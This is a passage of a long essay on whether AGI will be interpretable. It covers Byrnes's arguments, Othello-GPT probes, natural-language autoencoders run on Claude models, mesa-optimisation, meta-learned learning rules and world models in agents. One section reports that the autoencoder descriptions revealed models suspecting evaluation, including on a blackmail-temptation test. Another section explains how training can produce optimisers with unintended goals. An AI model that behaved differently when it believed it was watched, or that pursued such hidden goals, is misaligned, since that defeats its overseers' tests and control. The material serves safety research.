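Legg's theorem sets a minimum length for a predictor that must handle *every* sequence up to some level of complexity. A useful AI only has to handle the sequences that occur in its world, so the theorem doesn't show that it must be long, and even a long program can be well organised. Wyeth's argument from compression is stronger. Any regularity that a reader could use to summarise a file could also be used by a compressor to shorten it, so a perfectly compressed file looks random. If learning packs knowledge as tightly as it can, a readable version would take more space. However, real networks are not perfectly compressed, and researchers have found a good deal of regularity in them.

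### The case for one uniform network

If the complexity comes mainly from the world, as Byrnes thinks, dividing a system into specialised mechanisms might make it harder to study, as some people who discuss interpretability conclude. A uniform neural network does the same few operations everywhere, in a fixed order. A researcher can record every number in it, run it again on the same input and get the same result, or change one number and see what happens. A tool that works on one layer will probably work on the next. A system with thirty kinds of learned mechanism might need thirty sets of tools, plus a way to study how the mechanisms interact.

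This argument applies only to parts that learn. MuZero's tree search is a specialised mechanism, but nobody needs to decode it, because people wrote the code. Among learned parts, layers with the same design may still contain many different mechanisms that overlap in the same neurons. Networks often store more features than they have neurons, so each neuron helps represent several unrelated things, which researchers call superposition.

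An early example shows that researchers could read much of what a uniform network had learned, but could easily choose the wrong labels for it. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They then trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict a fact from a network's internal numbers, and these recovered which squares were black, white or empty. Changing the internal board state also changed which moves the model predicted. But the simplest probes, which just take a weighted sum of the numbers, did poorly. Nanda found in 2023 that the network organised the board by whether each disc belonged to the player about to move, and that the simplest probes worked well when they used this distinction instead of black and white.

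The researchers knew the true state of all 64 Othello squares after each move, but for most of what a large language model has learned, there are no known answers to check against.

### Reading a frontier model in English

By 2026, researchers could get English descriptions of a frontier model's internal states without choosing the labels in advance. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues did this at Anthropic with three Claude models, including Claude Opus 4.6 before its release (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026).

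The method uses two extra language models, both made from copies of the one under study. The first takes an activation, the list of numbers at one layer for one piece of text, and writes a description of it. The second sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers. Training rewards the first model for descriptions that allow a good reconstruction and trains the second to reconstruct better. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

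$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

where $h$ is the real activation, $\hat h$ is the reconstruction and $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The trained systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8, with Opus 4.6 below the two smaller models throughout. So between a fifth and two fifths of the variation was missing from the descriptions, and this was at a single layer. Variance is also only a rough measure of importance, since a small part of an activation could have a large effect on behaviour.

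The researchers did learn new things from the descriptions. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions referred to the user's supposed native language well before the model switched, sometimes before any plausible clue in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found English translations of questions paired with answers still in the original language.

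The researchers also tested whether the descriptions captured something the model used. When Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", they edited the description to refer to a mouse, converted the original and edited descriptions back into numbers, and added the difference to the model's activation. When they scaled up the difference enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention succeeded only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines made little sense.

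In another test, they looked for signs that the model suspected it was being evaluated. They sampled 50 places in each response and flagged the response if any description mentioned an evaluation. They flagged more than 5 percent of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven where the model never voiced a suspicion. They also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both about designing evaluations. But on a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the method found less suspicion than the model had openly expressed, partly because the 50 sampled places often missed the relevant passage.

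The descriptions also contained false statements at what Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call a "substantial rate", and further training did not reduce it. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Statements about general themes were correct more often than specific details, and statements that recurred at several places in a text were more reliable. The researchers could check these statements against the text, but they had no comparable way to check a statement about what the model believed.

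A program wrote all the labels, which weakens Byrnes's objection that nobody could label so much content automatically. The results also support part of the argument for uniform networks, because the same method worked on three models without anyone first locating a world model or a planner. But Wentworth's warning about labels still applies, because a fluent English description is easy to believe and checking its accuracy requires testing the unlabelled numbers.

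Attempts to trace circuits, the chains of internal steps that lead to an answer, also leave part of the model unexplained. Researchers replace parts of a model with more readable components and map how these affect each other. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) says these maps include "error nodes", which carry whatever the readable components failed to capture. One widely used kind of replacement reproduces the original model's output exactly on a given prompt, but only because the error nodes make up the difference. In a related method, removing the error nodes severely disrupts the model.

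### Four obstacles to relying on interpretability

Byrnes added a discussion of interpretability to his series on brain-like AGI after meeting several people who thought it alone would solve the safety problem. He supports the research, but *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* gives four reasons not to depend on it.

One worry is that some entries in a world model may resist description. An example is the thousands of unspoken habits that a charismatic salesperson uses. Even people who have these habits find them hard to put into words, so dividing an AI into separate parts would not make them easy to describe. A single black box would have the same entries, and its unlabelled learning rule and reward calculation would need describing too. The Anthropic results partly fit this worry, because the descriptions captured themes better than details.

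Even if careful study could explain any one entry, there would be millions to explain. This is true for both a single black box and separate parts, although known boundaries between parts may let an investigator search a smaller region first. Automation helps, but it takes a lot of computation. In the Anthropic method, a full-sized copy of the model writes a description of up to about 500 tokens (pieces of words) for each activation. Describing the activation behind every token the model reads or writes, at just one layer, could therefore require generating hundreds of times as much text as the original answer.

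Byrnes's third obstacle is online learning, which would put any explanation of the AGI's world model and desires out of date. This problem depends less on whether the AGI is a single black box or separate parts than on whether it keeps learning in use, and either kind could be built with fixed parameters. Developers could stop the learning more easily in a system with separate parts, because they know the update rule and can switch it off. In a single black box, the learning rule that matters could operate in the network's changing activations, so freezing the stored parameters would not necessarily stop it. This could also happen in a system with separate parts if one of them had developed a second learning algorithm.

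The last obstacle is competition. A company that kept pausing its AGI to study it could lose to a less careful company that let its AGI run at full speed. This pressure comes from the companies and their market, so it applies whether the AGI is a single black box or separate parts. Better tools would shorten the pauses, and a known update rule would make them easier, but a competitor that skipped them would still save time.

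Some people have told Byrnes that a brain-like world model would be easier to understand than a language model's. He considers this irrelevant, because developers would have to deal with all four problems even if it were true.

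## Whether people or an automated search would design the learning algorithm

Developers can switch off a learning rule only if they know where it is. They know this if they wrote the rule, but if an automated search produced it along with the rest of the system, they may not know that it exists. Most arguments about whether people or a search will design the learning algorithm are about how closely AI development will resemble evolution, the only process so far to produce human intelligence.

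### How training could produce an optimiser

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) explains how ordinary training could turn a network into an optimiser, a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap isn't an optimiser, although the person who searched for a shape that would keep water in the bottle was one. Most image classifiers aren't optimisers either, but a network could learn to run a planning algorithm. Both the learning algorithm that adjusts the parameters (the base optimiser) and the network itself (the mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word chosen as the opposite of "meta") would then be optimisers.

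Programmers choose the base optimiser's objective but not the mesa-optimiser's, which is whatever happened to work in training. Suppose an agent earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to look for doors or for red things. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, an agent that had learned to look for red things would navigate skilfully to the furniture.

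Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as an example from outside machine learning. Natural selection favours organisms that pass on their genes. Plants do this with fixed responses, but human brains also make plans, some of them for things selection never favoured, such as building computers or deciding not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues call this an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but they don't expect the analogy to survive close scrutiny.

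They also say the conditions for mesa-optimisation are poorly understood. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, divides the possible influences into the task (the training data and objective) and the base optimiser (the learning algorithm and network design).

A mesa-optimiser doesn't have to learn anything. A network that plans routes using fixed knowledge would count, and it could be inside a part whose purpose people understood. For the system to be a single black box, an automated search must also have designed its learning algorithm.

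### Three ingredients of the analogy

Byrnes argues against a specific version of the comparison, with three ingredients:

- **Outer and inner.** People write an outer algorithm, such as gradient descent (repeatedly changing the parameters in whatever direction reduces the error), and it searches automatically for an inner algorithm.
- **Outer as lead designer.** The search does most of the real design work, and people looking at the result can't tell how it works.
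- **Inner as AGI.** The inner algorithm is the AGI, and it can answer a hard question without the outer algorithm running. People don't solve hard problems by having children and waiting for their descendants to work out the answer.

Byrnes expects AGI to have at most two of these. If the search only tunes settings, people are still the lead designers. If the outer algorithm has to keep running while the AGI thinks, which he considers likely, a closer comparison is a person learning during a lifetime.

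In the discussion under the essay, Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, wrote that he thought evolution was a good illustration of how a system can end up with goals its training didn't intend, but not of how people would build AGI. Byrnes was disputing only the second use of the analogy, so the red-door problem remains even if Byrnes is right.

### How engineers have copied nature

Byrnes's first argument is historical. Engineers who wanted a machine that flaps its wings studied birds and aerodynamics, built prototypes and fixed what went wrong. They didn't run thousands of generations of simulated animals and keep the best fliers. The Wright brothers likewise borrowed ideas from soaring birds. Researchers working on artificial photosynthesis do use automated search, but only for narrow questions, such as which molecule to put in one place in a design that people have already worked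 out.

One commenter replied that machine learning is unlike these fields because it already depends on enormous automated searches. Gradient descent had greatly improved trained networks with little change to the outer algorithm. If a field's early successes all came from search, it wouldn't be surprising for later ones to come from search too.

Byrnes conceded that roboticists probably wouldn't think of evolving a wing-flapping robot even if that were the best method, whereas machine-learning researchers would. But he said the outer algorithms had also changed in important ways, and gave transformers as one example. We therefore learn little about AI from the history of flight, and the history of learning algorithms is a better guide.

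### Who invented the existing learning algorithms

Byrnes wrote in 2021 that people had invented, understood and programmed every learning algorithm his readers had heard of. His explanation was that automated design suits algorithms that need little computation to run but are very complicated, such as an image classifier, which can label thousands of pictures a second and has to store what trucks look like. A learning algorithm, by contrast, can occupy a supercomputer for weeks and works by simple principles, such as that things seen once will probably turn up again and that things are often made of other things.

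In the sharpest response, a commenter listed research that Byrnes had left out, including AutoML-Zero, which evolves machine-learning programs from basic mathematical operations. The commenter asked why a 2021 paper by John Co-Reyes and colleagues wasn't an example of evolutionary search inventing temporal-difference learning. That method, which people had invented decades earlier, corrects a value estimate using the next reward and the estimate that follows it.

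Co-Reyes and colleagues searched for a loss function, the formula that a reinforcement-learning agent tries to minimise. One of their best results was

$$L=\delta^2+0.1\,Q(s,a),\qquad \delta=Q(s,a)-\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_{\text{target}}(s',a')\right]$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the estimated value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $Q_{\text{target}}$ is an older copy of the estimator. The $\delta^2$ term is ordinary temporal-difference learning. The other term lowers the value estimates, which helps because agents of this kind tend to overestimate them.

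Byrnes calculated that the search had chosen among fewer than about $2^{104}$ possible formulas, so specifying its choice takes at most about 104 bits, or 13 bytes. To run the resulting algorithm, he guessed he would first have to write thousands of lines of ordinary code for storing experience, choosing actions and doing gradient descent. The researchers had deliberately designed their search language to express existing algorithms, so temporal-difference learning was among the options. They could also explain the winning formula, so it was not a black box.

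This answers the claim that a search had already done the main design work, but it doesn't show that searches can't find good learning algorithms. If these algorithms are as simple as Byrnes believes, an automated search could find one more easily because it would have fewer bits to specify. People could also read a simple algorithm, so his argument is better evidence that the learning algorithm will be understandable than that a person will invent it.

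Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had commented on a draft, thought the important design work happened in training. Training determines which layers of a network handle vision and which region handles language, much as evolution shaped the large-scale organisation of the brain. Even if people specified a few big modules, he expected training to determine most of how they worked inside, as evolution did for the hundreds of regions that appear in nearly every human brain. Byrnes guessed that specifying the cortex's regions and their connections would take hundreds or perhaps low thousands of bits, which could come from a search, neuroscience or trial and error. Even if people didn't know why one region learned faster than another, they would know why the system learned at all. He and Ngo agreed on much of the likely process but disagreed about how much structure had to be opaque before the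 search should be called the "lead designer".

### Five ways a system could come to understand the world

Byrnes's next argument starts from the premise that any AGI must be able to take in unorganised data and keep building a web of concepts, with new ones built on old ones. He divides the possibilities into five cases.

| Case | How the system builds its knowledge | Byrnes's view |
|---|---|---|
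| 1 | The inner algorithm builds knowledge only while the outer algorithm keeps editing it | Very plausible, and how people learn within a lifetime |
| 2 | The inner algorithm learns everything by itself, starting from nothing after each edit | How evolution produced the brain, but too slow for engineers |
| 3 | The inner algorithm can start from nothing, but developers carry its knowledge over between versions | Plausible, but people must design the store of knowledge |
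| 4 | People build the starting knowledge, and the inner algorithm extends it | People again design the store |
| 5 | The search builds the starting knowledge and also the ability to extend it | The evolution analogy could hold, but he doubts this will happen |

Case 2 fails because the search would take too long. A child takes years to acquire common sense, and early AGI programs would barely work, so Byrnes guesses that each run would take at least weeks. Suppose a run takes one week and shows only which of two versions did better. The search then gains at most one bit a week, or about 520 bits in ten years. Testing a thousand versions at once and keeping the best gains about ten bits a week, since $2^{10}$ is roughly 1,000. That is enough to choose a formula like the one Co-Reyes and colleagues found, but not to design something large from scratch. Programmers wouldn't wait for the search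 anyway. They would look at each result, form a theory about what went wrong, and run smaller tests.

Pope's 2023 essay *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* gives a reason based on efficiency for the same conclusion. Pope explains that the best known way to use a fixed amount of computing power is to train one big model, not to divide it among millions of tiny models with slightly different designs. Developers may first use small models to tune the process, but this search is a preliminary step, whereas in evolution the search was the whole process.

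A commenter objected to Case 3, arguing that an evolutionary search could itself copy pieces of a learned brain into the next generation, so people wouldn't need to design a separate store of knowledge. Byrnes answered that something would first have to distinguish the learned content from the learning algorithm. A search could scramble different subsets of the bits and see what broke, but this would take a lot of computation, and if it mistook faulty pieces of the learning algorithm for knowledge, it would leave them in place. He called the idea unlikely but said he hadn't disproved it.

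### Solving the problem twice

Case 5 matters most because language models already resemble it. They gain a great deal of knowledge in training and can work out some new things while their parameters stay fixed. Byrnes calls his treatment of this case the weakest link in this part of his argument.

Byrnes had trouble seeing what training task would produce the system in Case 5, which must start out knowing a lot and also be an excellent learner. A system trained to read a biology textbook and pass a quiz can succeed by learning from the book during the task, or by already knowing biology when the task begins. The more it knows at the start, the less the task rewards learning. This conflict did not arise in evolution because a genome is too small to hold a textbook's worth of knowledge for every subject, so brains had to learn.

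Byrnes's other reason for doubt is that developers would have to solve the central problem of AGI twice. Suppose a system has learned that demand curves usually slope downwards, and then reads that many studies find no unemployment from minimum wages. It needs a more sophisticated view that fits both facts and that it can build on later. During training, gradient descent would make this change by editing stored parameters. In use, the trained network would have to make an equivalent change in its activations, which are temporary. People wrote the first procedure, but nobody would understand the second. A person's brain uses the same process whether or not the occasion is called "training". Byrnes expects programmers to get the first procedure working, have trouble with the second, and leave the first one running when the system is in use.

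Shah replied that GPT-3 was already doing what Byrnes described. When given a few examples of a task, it relies on its processing of them to answer the next one. Researchers call this in-context learning. A system with fixed parameters could also write to an external memory and read it back, or carry forward a very large set of temporary numbers. On this view, the system could learn linear algebra without changing its parameters. Shah expected developers to keep updating models, but in cycles of training and use that lasted days or longer.

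Byrnes thought the difficulty was organisation more than storage space. Someone who starts a job repairing bicycles soon knows thousands of connected facts, such as how a loose chain looks, how it feels to the rider, and what it does to your fingers. The brain stores these so that the right one comes up at the right moment, which a growing pile of notes doesn't do. He compared in-context learning to understanding a "banana hat" the first time you see one. You combine two ideas you already have, which is impressive, but you couldn't learn linear algebra that way, because each new concept depends on others that are also new.

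Ngo expected AGI to edit its own parameters while in use, because he agreed that it would be odd for a system to keep its English in its parameters and its French in a separate memory, with each working differently. But he thought training would probably produce the rule for making those edits. If so, Byrnes could be right that learning must continue but wrong that people will know how the learning works.

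### Why learning to learn is hard to avoid

There is a simple theoretical reason to expect some learned learning. Take a network and train it to predict coin flips, using a new coin for each sequence, with every bias equally likely. At the start of a sequence, the network can't know the bias. The best possible prediction after seeing $h$ heads in $n$ flips is

$$P(\text{heads next})=\frac{h+1}{n+2}$$

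After three heads in four flips, this gives 4/6, or two thirds. A network that predicts well has to compute something close to this, so it must use the early flips to learn about the coin, even though its parameters no longer change. Nobody wrote the counting rule. The general version replaces the coin's bias with any hidden fact $\tau$ about the task:

$$q^*(x_{n+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)=\int p(x_{n+1}\mid\tau)\,p(\tau\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)\,d\tau$$

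The right-hand side is the average of the predictions for each possible task, weighted by how probable that task is given what the network has seen. This is Bayesian learning, and it minimises the average prediction error that language models are trained to reduce. *Meta-learned models of cognition* bases a research programme in psychology on the same correspondence.

A reply quoted in *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* calls the reinforcement-learning version of learning to learn "extremely basic RL theory". In the experiments, each episode presented new slot machines, and the agent learned to try them out and then stick with the one that paid best, as any good policy must when the payouts are hidden. The reply was meant to temper excitement about learning algorithms appearing spontaneously, but it also strengthens the claim that learning to learn is nearly inevitable.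 If ordinary theory predicts this behaviour whenever earlier observations reveal something useful about later ones, then training on varied data will routinely produce it.

The counting rule learns only about coins. In 2022, Shivam Garg and colleagues found that small transformers trained on many linear functions could learn new ones from examples in the input, almost as accurately as the standard statistical method. No programmer wrote that learning algorithm, but it is still narrow. Training on most of the internet covers far more kinds of hidden fact, so the learning should be correspondingly broader. The theory doesn't settle whether it amounts to the open-ended building of knowledge that Byrnes had in mind.

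It does weaken his historical claim. One commenter pointed out that GPT-3 could read a thousand-word article and answer questions about it, which seems to meet Byrnes's description of a learning algorithm. If Byrnes excluded it because people don't understand it, his claim that people designed all the other learning algorithms would be true by definition. The same commenter considered recent progress in meta-learning disappointing, but thought this should raise the estimated computation for a fully automated approach from about $10^{28}$ operations to about $10^{33}$, not rule the approach out.

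### Whether the cortex learns from scratch

Byrnes doubts that nature contains any example of Case 5. His doubt depends on his claim that the cortex learns from scratch. *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* defines the phrase to mean that, before any learning, the cortex's output helps the animal no more often than chance. A cortex that learns from scratch isn't a blank slate, because the genome still supplies the learning rule, the large-scale wiring and the settings. Even a cortex with 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 places would fit the definition, although Byrnes thinks the real cortex is much more uniform.

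The genome is smaller than one gigabyte, and the cortex has over 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. If each synapse stored one bit, together they would store more than 12,500 gigabytes. Byrnes later corrected this comparison after a reader pointed out that the number of synapses doesn't determine how much information they store, since a perfectly regular grid of synapses would store none. He still thinks that almost all of an adult's knowledge must come from learning, which the figures do support.

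Some of the brain's knowledge could still be innate. A gigabyte can hold a language model with about 500 million parameters, at the usual two bytes each, so even a fraction of the genome could in principle hold a useful amount of knowledge. Byrnes needs other evidence to show that all of the brain's knowledge is learned, rather than almost all. He points out that the areas of cortex that handle vision, language and movement have much the same circuitry. A single learning algorithm fed different data could explain this, and he can't see how similar circuits could do such different jobs without learning. He also points to the 50 billion granule cells in the cerebellum, which appear to mix their inputs partly at random. If the mixing is random, later cells must learn what the mixtures mean before they can use them.

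Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker would probably disagree, since they think evolution gave the mind specialised innate modules. Byrnes also lists Joshua Tenenbaum and other cognitive scientists who model thought as probabilistic programs. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador stresses how much animals can do without practice. In an article from Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, he attributes this to innate structures specified in DNA and describes human neural circuits as "primed and ready to learn language".

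Some of this evidence fits both views. Byrnes attributes newborn abilities to the brainstem and hypothalamus, which he agrees don't learn from scratch. Wiring that makes language easier to learn would be innate structure without innate knowledge. Experiments on babies could help settle the question, but they are hard to interpret. Researchers have argued for decades about whether newborns who stick out their tongues are imitating an adult, or would do the same in response to flashing lights and music. A three-month-old has also been awake for about four million seconds, so could have learned a lot already. Asterisk's essay places much of evolution's contribution elsewhere, in many specialised training signals that guide what each part of the cortex learns.

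If Byrnes is right, evolution found a compact learning algorithm and some innate drives, and engineers could write down something similar. If instead the cortex starts with substantial knowledge, evolution did something closer to pretraining, which is a precedent for Case 5. Engineers could reach Case 5 even without that precedent. Byrnes points out, for example, that a snapshot of an adult brain running on a computer would begin with knowledge and keep learning.

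### What a black box would cost to run

Byrnes's last argument concerns speed. Two GPT models, one trained on English and one on images, make a computer perform almost exactly the same low-level operations in the same order, but with different numbers. A fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies, and quicksort, which sorts a list, make it perform very different operations, because a compiler translated the different source code of each into instructions that suit it.

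You could force these two programs to use the same operations by having both computers simulate one simple universal machine step by step. Both would still give the right answers, but perhaps thousands or millions of times more slowly. Byrnes thinks a black box would be slowed in the same way. If the inner algorithm needs random-access memory and the programmers don't know that, the search may build an imitation of memory out of matrix multiplications and leave the chip's real memory unused. A "superintelligent compiler" could recognize and replace the imitation, but Byrnes doesn't expect to have one before AGI.

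A commenter thought the penalty would be small, because developers can choose a network design that suits fast hardware, and training will produce algorithms that use the operations it runs efficiently. For any two algorithms, the loss is at most a factor of two, because a chip could give half its area to each. The commenter expected a well-chosen uniform design to run almost any important algorithm with an overhead well under tenfold.

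Byrnes answered with the example of tree search, in which a program has to query its model, keep track of its place, play out imagined moves, and go back to update the results. He found it hard to imagine an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, doing this efficiently without anyone having thought of tree search. He argued that using a better network than an LSTM would mean people were inventing better learning algorithms, as he had predicted. Neither of them had measurements. The size of the penalty also depends on how many different kinds of calculation AGI needs. Byrnes pointed to AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, which has a long list of specialised components. Shah pointed to OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2 at a professional level using one standard learning algorithm, a hand-shaped reward and a lot of tuning.

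Tool use has since weakened the sorting example, because a language model that needs to sort a million numbers can write a short program and run it at full speed on an ordinary processor. This doesn't help with calculations that have to happen inside the network at every step. If learning is one of those calculations, Byrnes's penalty could still apply to it.

### A learning rule found by search

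Byrnes dismissed meta-learning in 2021, adding that any exceptions had "not led to state-of-the-art results, tellingly". In 2025, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at DeepMind published a meta-learning method that did lead to such results. Lehman (2025), in a commentary in *Nature*, says the method can create a state-of-the-art reinforcement-learning algorithm, in a field where human programmers had designed most of the algorithms.

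Oh and colleagues used a neural network, which they call a meta-network, as the learning rule. It takes an agent's recent actions, rewards and predictions, and returns targets for the agent to move towards. Some of the agent's outputs have ordinary meanings, such as its policy. Others are lists of numbers with no assigned meaning, which left the search to determine what the agent should predict. The search ran many agents on many games, calculated how small changes to the meta-network would have affected the rewards that agents earned after learning from it, and adjusted the meta-network to increase those rewards.

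The rule they found using 57 Atari games scored 13.86 on those games, ahead of every earlier method, including MuZero. The score is an average that leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1. The rule also beat MuZero on ProcGen, a set of games that the search had not used, so it was not merely tuned to Atari.

This contradicts Byrnes's historical generalisation, and the arithmetic that made Case 2 look hopeless doesn't apply to it. The search used gradients, which give a direction of improvement for every parameter of the meta-network at once. It could do this after short stretches of learning, instead of waiting for an agent to finish a lifetime and then recording one win or loss. It is unclear whether this method would work for agents that need months to show their quality.

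The discovered rule is opaque in the way Byrnes had thought unlikely, because it is a network full of unlabelled numbers rather than a one-line formula like the one from Co-Reyes and colleagues. Oh and colleagues had to run experiments to learn what the unnamed predictions were for, and found that they tended to change shortly before important events such as rewards.

Yet people designed the system's overall structure, so the whole isn't a single black box. They wrote the code that separates the agent from the meta-network, decided what information passes between them, and supplied the reward. Anyone can freeze the learning rule or replace it. Neither of Byrnes's two histories includes a learning rule whose place and function are known but which nobody can read. Developers could turn off the learning, but they would have trouble predicting what it would do to an agent in a new environment.

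### Learning while in use

Research on continual learning has also blurred the line between writing a learning rule and finding one. In *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2024), Yu Sun and colleagues replaced the temporary memory in a language model with a small model that trains as it reads. For each new token $x_t$, its parameters $W$ change by one step of gradient descent:

$$W_t=W_{t-1}-\eta\,\nabla\ell(W_{t-1};x_t)$$

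The step size is $\eta$, and $\ell$ measures how badly the small model reconstructs one version of the token from another. People wrote the update, but ordinary training beforehand chose which versions of the token to use, and so determined what the small model would learn from the text. In models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, predictions kept improving as the text got longer, while those of Mamba, a rival design, stopped improving after about 16,000 tokens.

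Here Byrnes and Ngo would each be partly right. Some parameters change during use, as both expected. People can read the rule for changing them, as Byrnes predicted, but training has shaped what the rule does, as Ngo predicted. An investigator could find the equation in the source code but would still need to study the numbers set by training to know what the system tended to remember.

Most language models use Shah's approach, with fixed parameters, long inputs and notes that they write to files and read back. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* still treats continual learning as a central feature of the AGI that Byrnes is worried about, and presents today's language models as something different. As these models become more useful, it is harder to argue that fixed parameters are a serious obstacle in practice, since a model can do a lot of new work by combining what it knows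 with well-kept notes. The bicycle-repair argument still has some force for work that depends on thousands of new and connected concepts.

### When AI systems write the algorithm

The 2021 debate was mostly about whether human engineers or a blind search would design the learning algorithm, but AI systems can also do the engineering. A language model can read the literature, propose a new learning rule, write it in Python, test it and explain the result. This is close to what Byrnes calls "the usual engineering approach", except that no person has to do it.

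AI already does some of this work, but it can also speed up research without inventing learning rules, by writing routine code, running experiments or tuning rules that people invented. Faster progress alone therefore wouldn't show whether people or AI were leading the design.

Some of Byrnes's arguments would also change if the engineers were AIs. His claim that learning algorithms are simple enough for people to invent would apply at least as well to a capable AI. The run-time argument would favour AI-written code over a black box, because a compiler could optimise the code in the usual way. But he would lose one reason for expecting people to understand the result, which is that a human inventor normally knows why an algorithm ought to work. If an AI invented the algorithm, people would have to check whether the AI's explanation of it was right.

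An AI could also use an outer search, perhaps one that human researchers would find too tedious or complicated to set up. The result could resemble the DeepMind meta-network, with readable code around an unreadable rule. Or the AI could write out the whole algorithm, but too quickly for reviewers to keep up. Reviewers would need to check the names and comments in such code, for the reasons Wentworth gives about labels on diagrams. If the code is readable, however, a reviewer can, for example, find and block every instruction that changes the stored parameters without knowing why the learning rule works.

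## Whether distinct parts form inside a network trained as a whole

People can write every line of a learning rule and still use it, with a single score, to train one large network that has no planned divisions. A world model, a planner and a value function might then form inside the network without anyone designing them. Or the network might learn the right behaviour without forming any parts that match those names. One reason to expect no such parts is that keeping them separate takes extra resources.

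### What it costs to keep the goal apart from the skill

If the parts were fully separate, an engineer could replace the world model, the reward function or the planner without changing the others. But the system would have to do extra work each time it made a decision.

For example, an agent might have to reach a coin at the right end of a corridor of ten cells. It can step left or right, and stepping into an end wall leaves it where it is. A planner that looks ten steps ahead compares $2^{10}=1{,}024$ sequences of moves before each step. Even if it computes shared beginnings only once, it needs $2+4+\dots+1{,}024=2{,}046$ predictions from its world model. A trained policy for the same task is a table with "right" in all ten entries, and it needs one lookup per step.

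If the coin is then moved to cell 1, the planner receives the new reward function, runs the same search and walks left. The policy keeps walking right, and since it never reaches cell 1, it can't learn about the coin there unless something makes it explore. A value function would also be wrong. If each step of delay reduces the coin's value by a tenth, training gave cell 9 a value of 1, cell 8 a value of 0.9, and so on down to about 0.48 for cell 2. But cell 2 is now next to the coin, so its value should be 1.

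Researchers call this trade-off amortisation. Training does the planning in advance and stores the results, which suit the reward used in training. Training on one reward also doesn't make a network keep facts that the reward doesn't depend on. If every cell in the corridor had different wallpaper, a full world model would predict the patterns, but a network that had learned "always go right" would store neither the patterns nor even the corridor's length.

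The corridor example overstates how many predictions a planner needs. A better planner could work out the value of all ten cells in ten sweeps of 20 predictions each. But this method fails in a world with more situations than anyone could list, so some amortisation is hard to avoid. Byrnes's separate-parts design also uses amortisation, so if somebody changed the reward function, the value function would be out of date until it relearned.

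There are also intermediate designs. If the policy takes the coin's position as a second input, its table grows to 100 entries, but it adapts at once when the coin moves. How separate a system's parts are depends on how much computation it can use for each decision and how many different goals it has to serve. A system with one job can merge everything, while a general one has to keep more of what it learns about the world. That knowledge could still be scattered across the network.

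### Reading a quantity and removing a part

Much of the evidence about trained networks comes from probes, like the ones that recovered the Othello board. A successful probe shows that the information is present in an accessible form, but the rest of the network may not use it. If it doesn't, changing that information won't change the network's output.

To show that a network uses a quantity, researchers change the network's internal representation of that quantity and check that its behaviour changes to match. To show that the network contains a separate part, they should also check that the part passes the damage test and, if it is replaceable, the swap test.

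*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) identifies an internal representation of a language model's output entropy, which measures how spread out the model's predictions for the next token are. Researchers could read the entropy from this representation, but changing the representation had almost no effect on the entropy. When they pushed the representation across a range of 0.93 nats (a unit of entropy), the real entropy moved by only 0.04 nats in chat and 0.06 in ordinary text. It would have moved by about the full 0.93 nats if the representation controlled it. Pushing a related representation, of surprise, did change the entropy.

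A failed push doesn't prove that a network ignores a quantity, however, because the best direction for reading it may be a poor one for changing it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) predicts the effect $S$ of pushing along a probe's direction $w$, compared with pushing along $\Delta\mu$, the difference between the average activations of two classes:

$$\frac{S(w)}{S(\Delta\mu)}\approx\frac{a_w}{a_{\Delta\mu}}\cos(w,\Delta\mu)$$

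Here $a$ is how hard one can push in each direction before the side effects reach a fixed limit. The best probes had cosines of only 0.25 to 0.46, but the limit allowed pushes 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard along them, so the formula gives them about a third to two thirds of the effect.

### What an agent's choices reveal about its world

The 100-entry table has no world model written into it, but someone who studied it could work out the order of the cells. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. If an agent can reach a wide enough variety of goals, its choices alone determine an approximate model of its environment.

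The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can see the current state, that it can get from any state to any other, that the rules never change, and that there are at least two actions. Goals are sequences of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. Let $n$ be the longest sequence the agent can handle, and let $\delta$ be its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. If $P$ is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the recovered estimate $\hat P$ satisfies

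$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Suppose a lever opens a door half the time, and an agent achieves at least 90 percent of the best possible success rate on goals with up to 101 steps. The lever's probability of opening the door can then be estimated from the agent's choices to within 0.075. If the goals have up to 1,001 steps, the error is at most 0.024.

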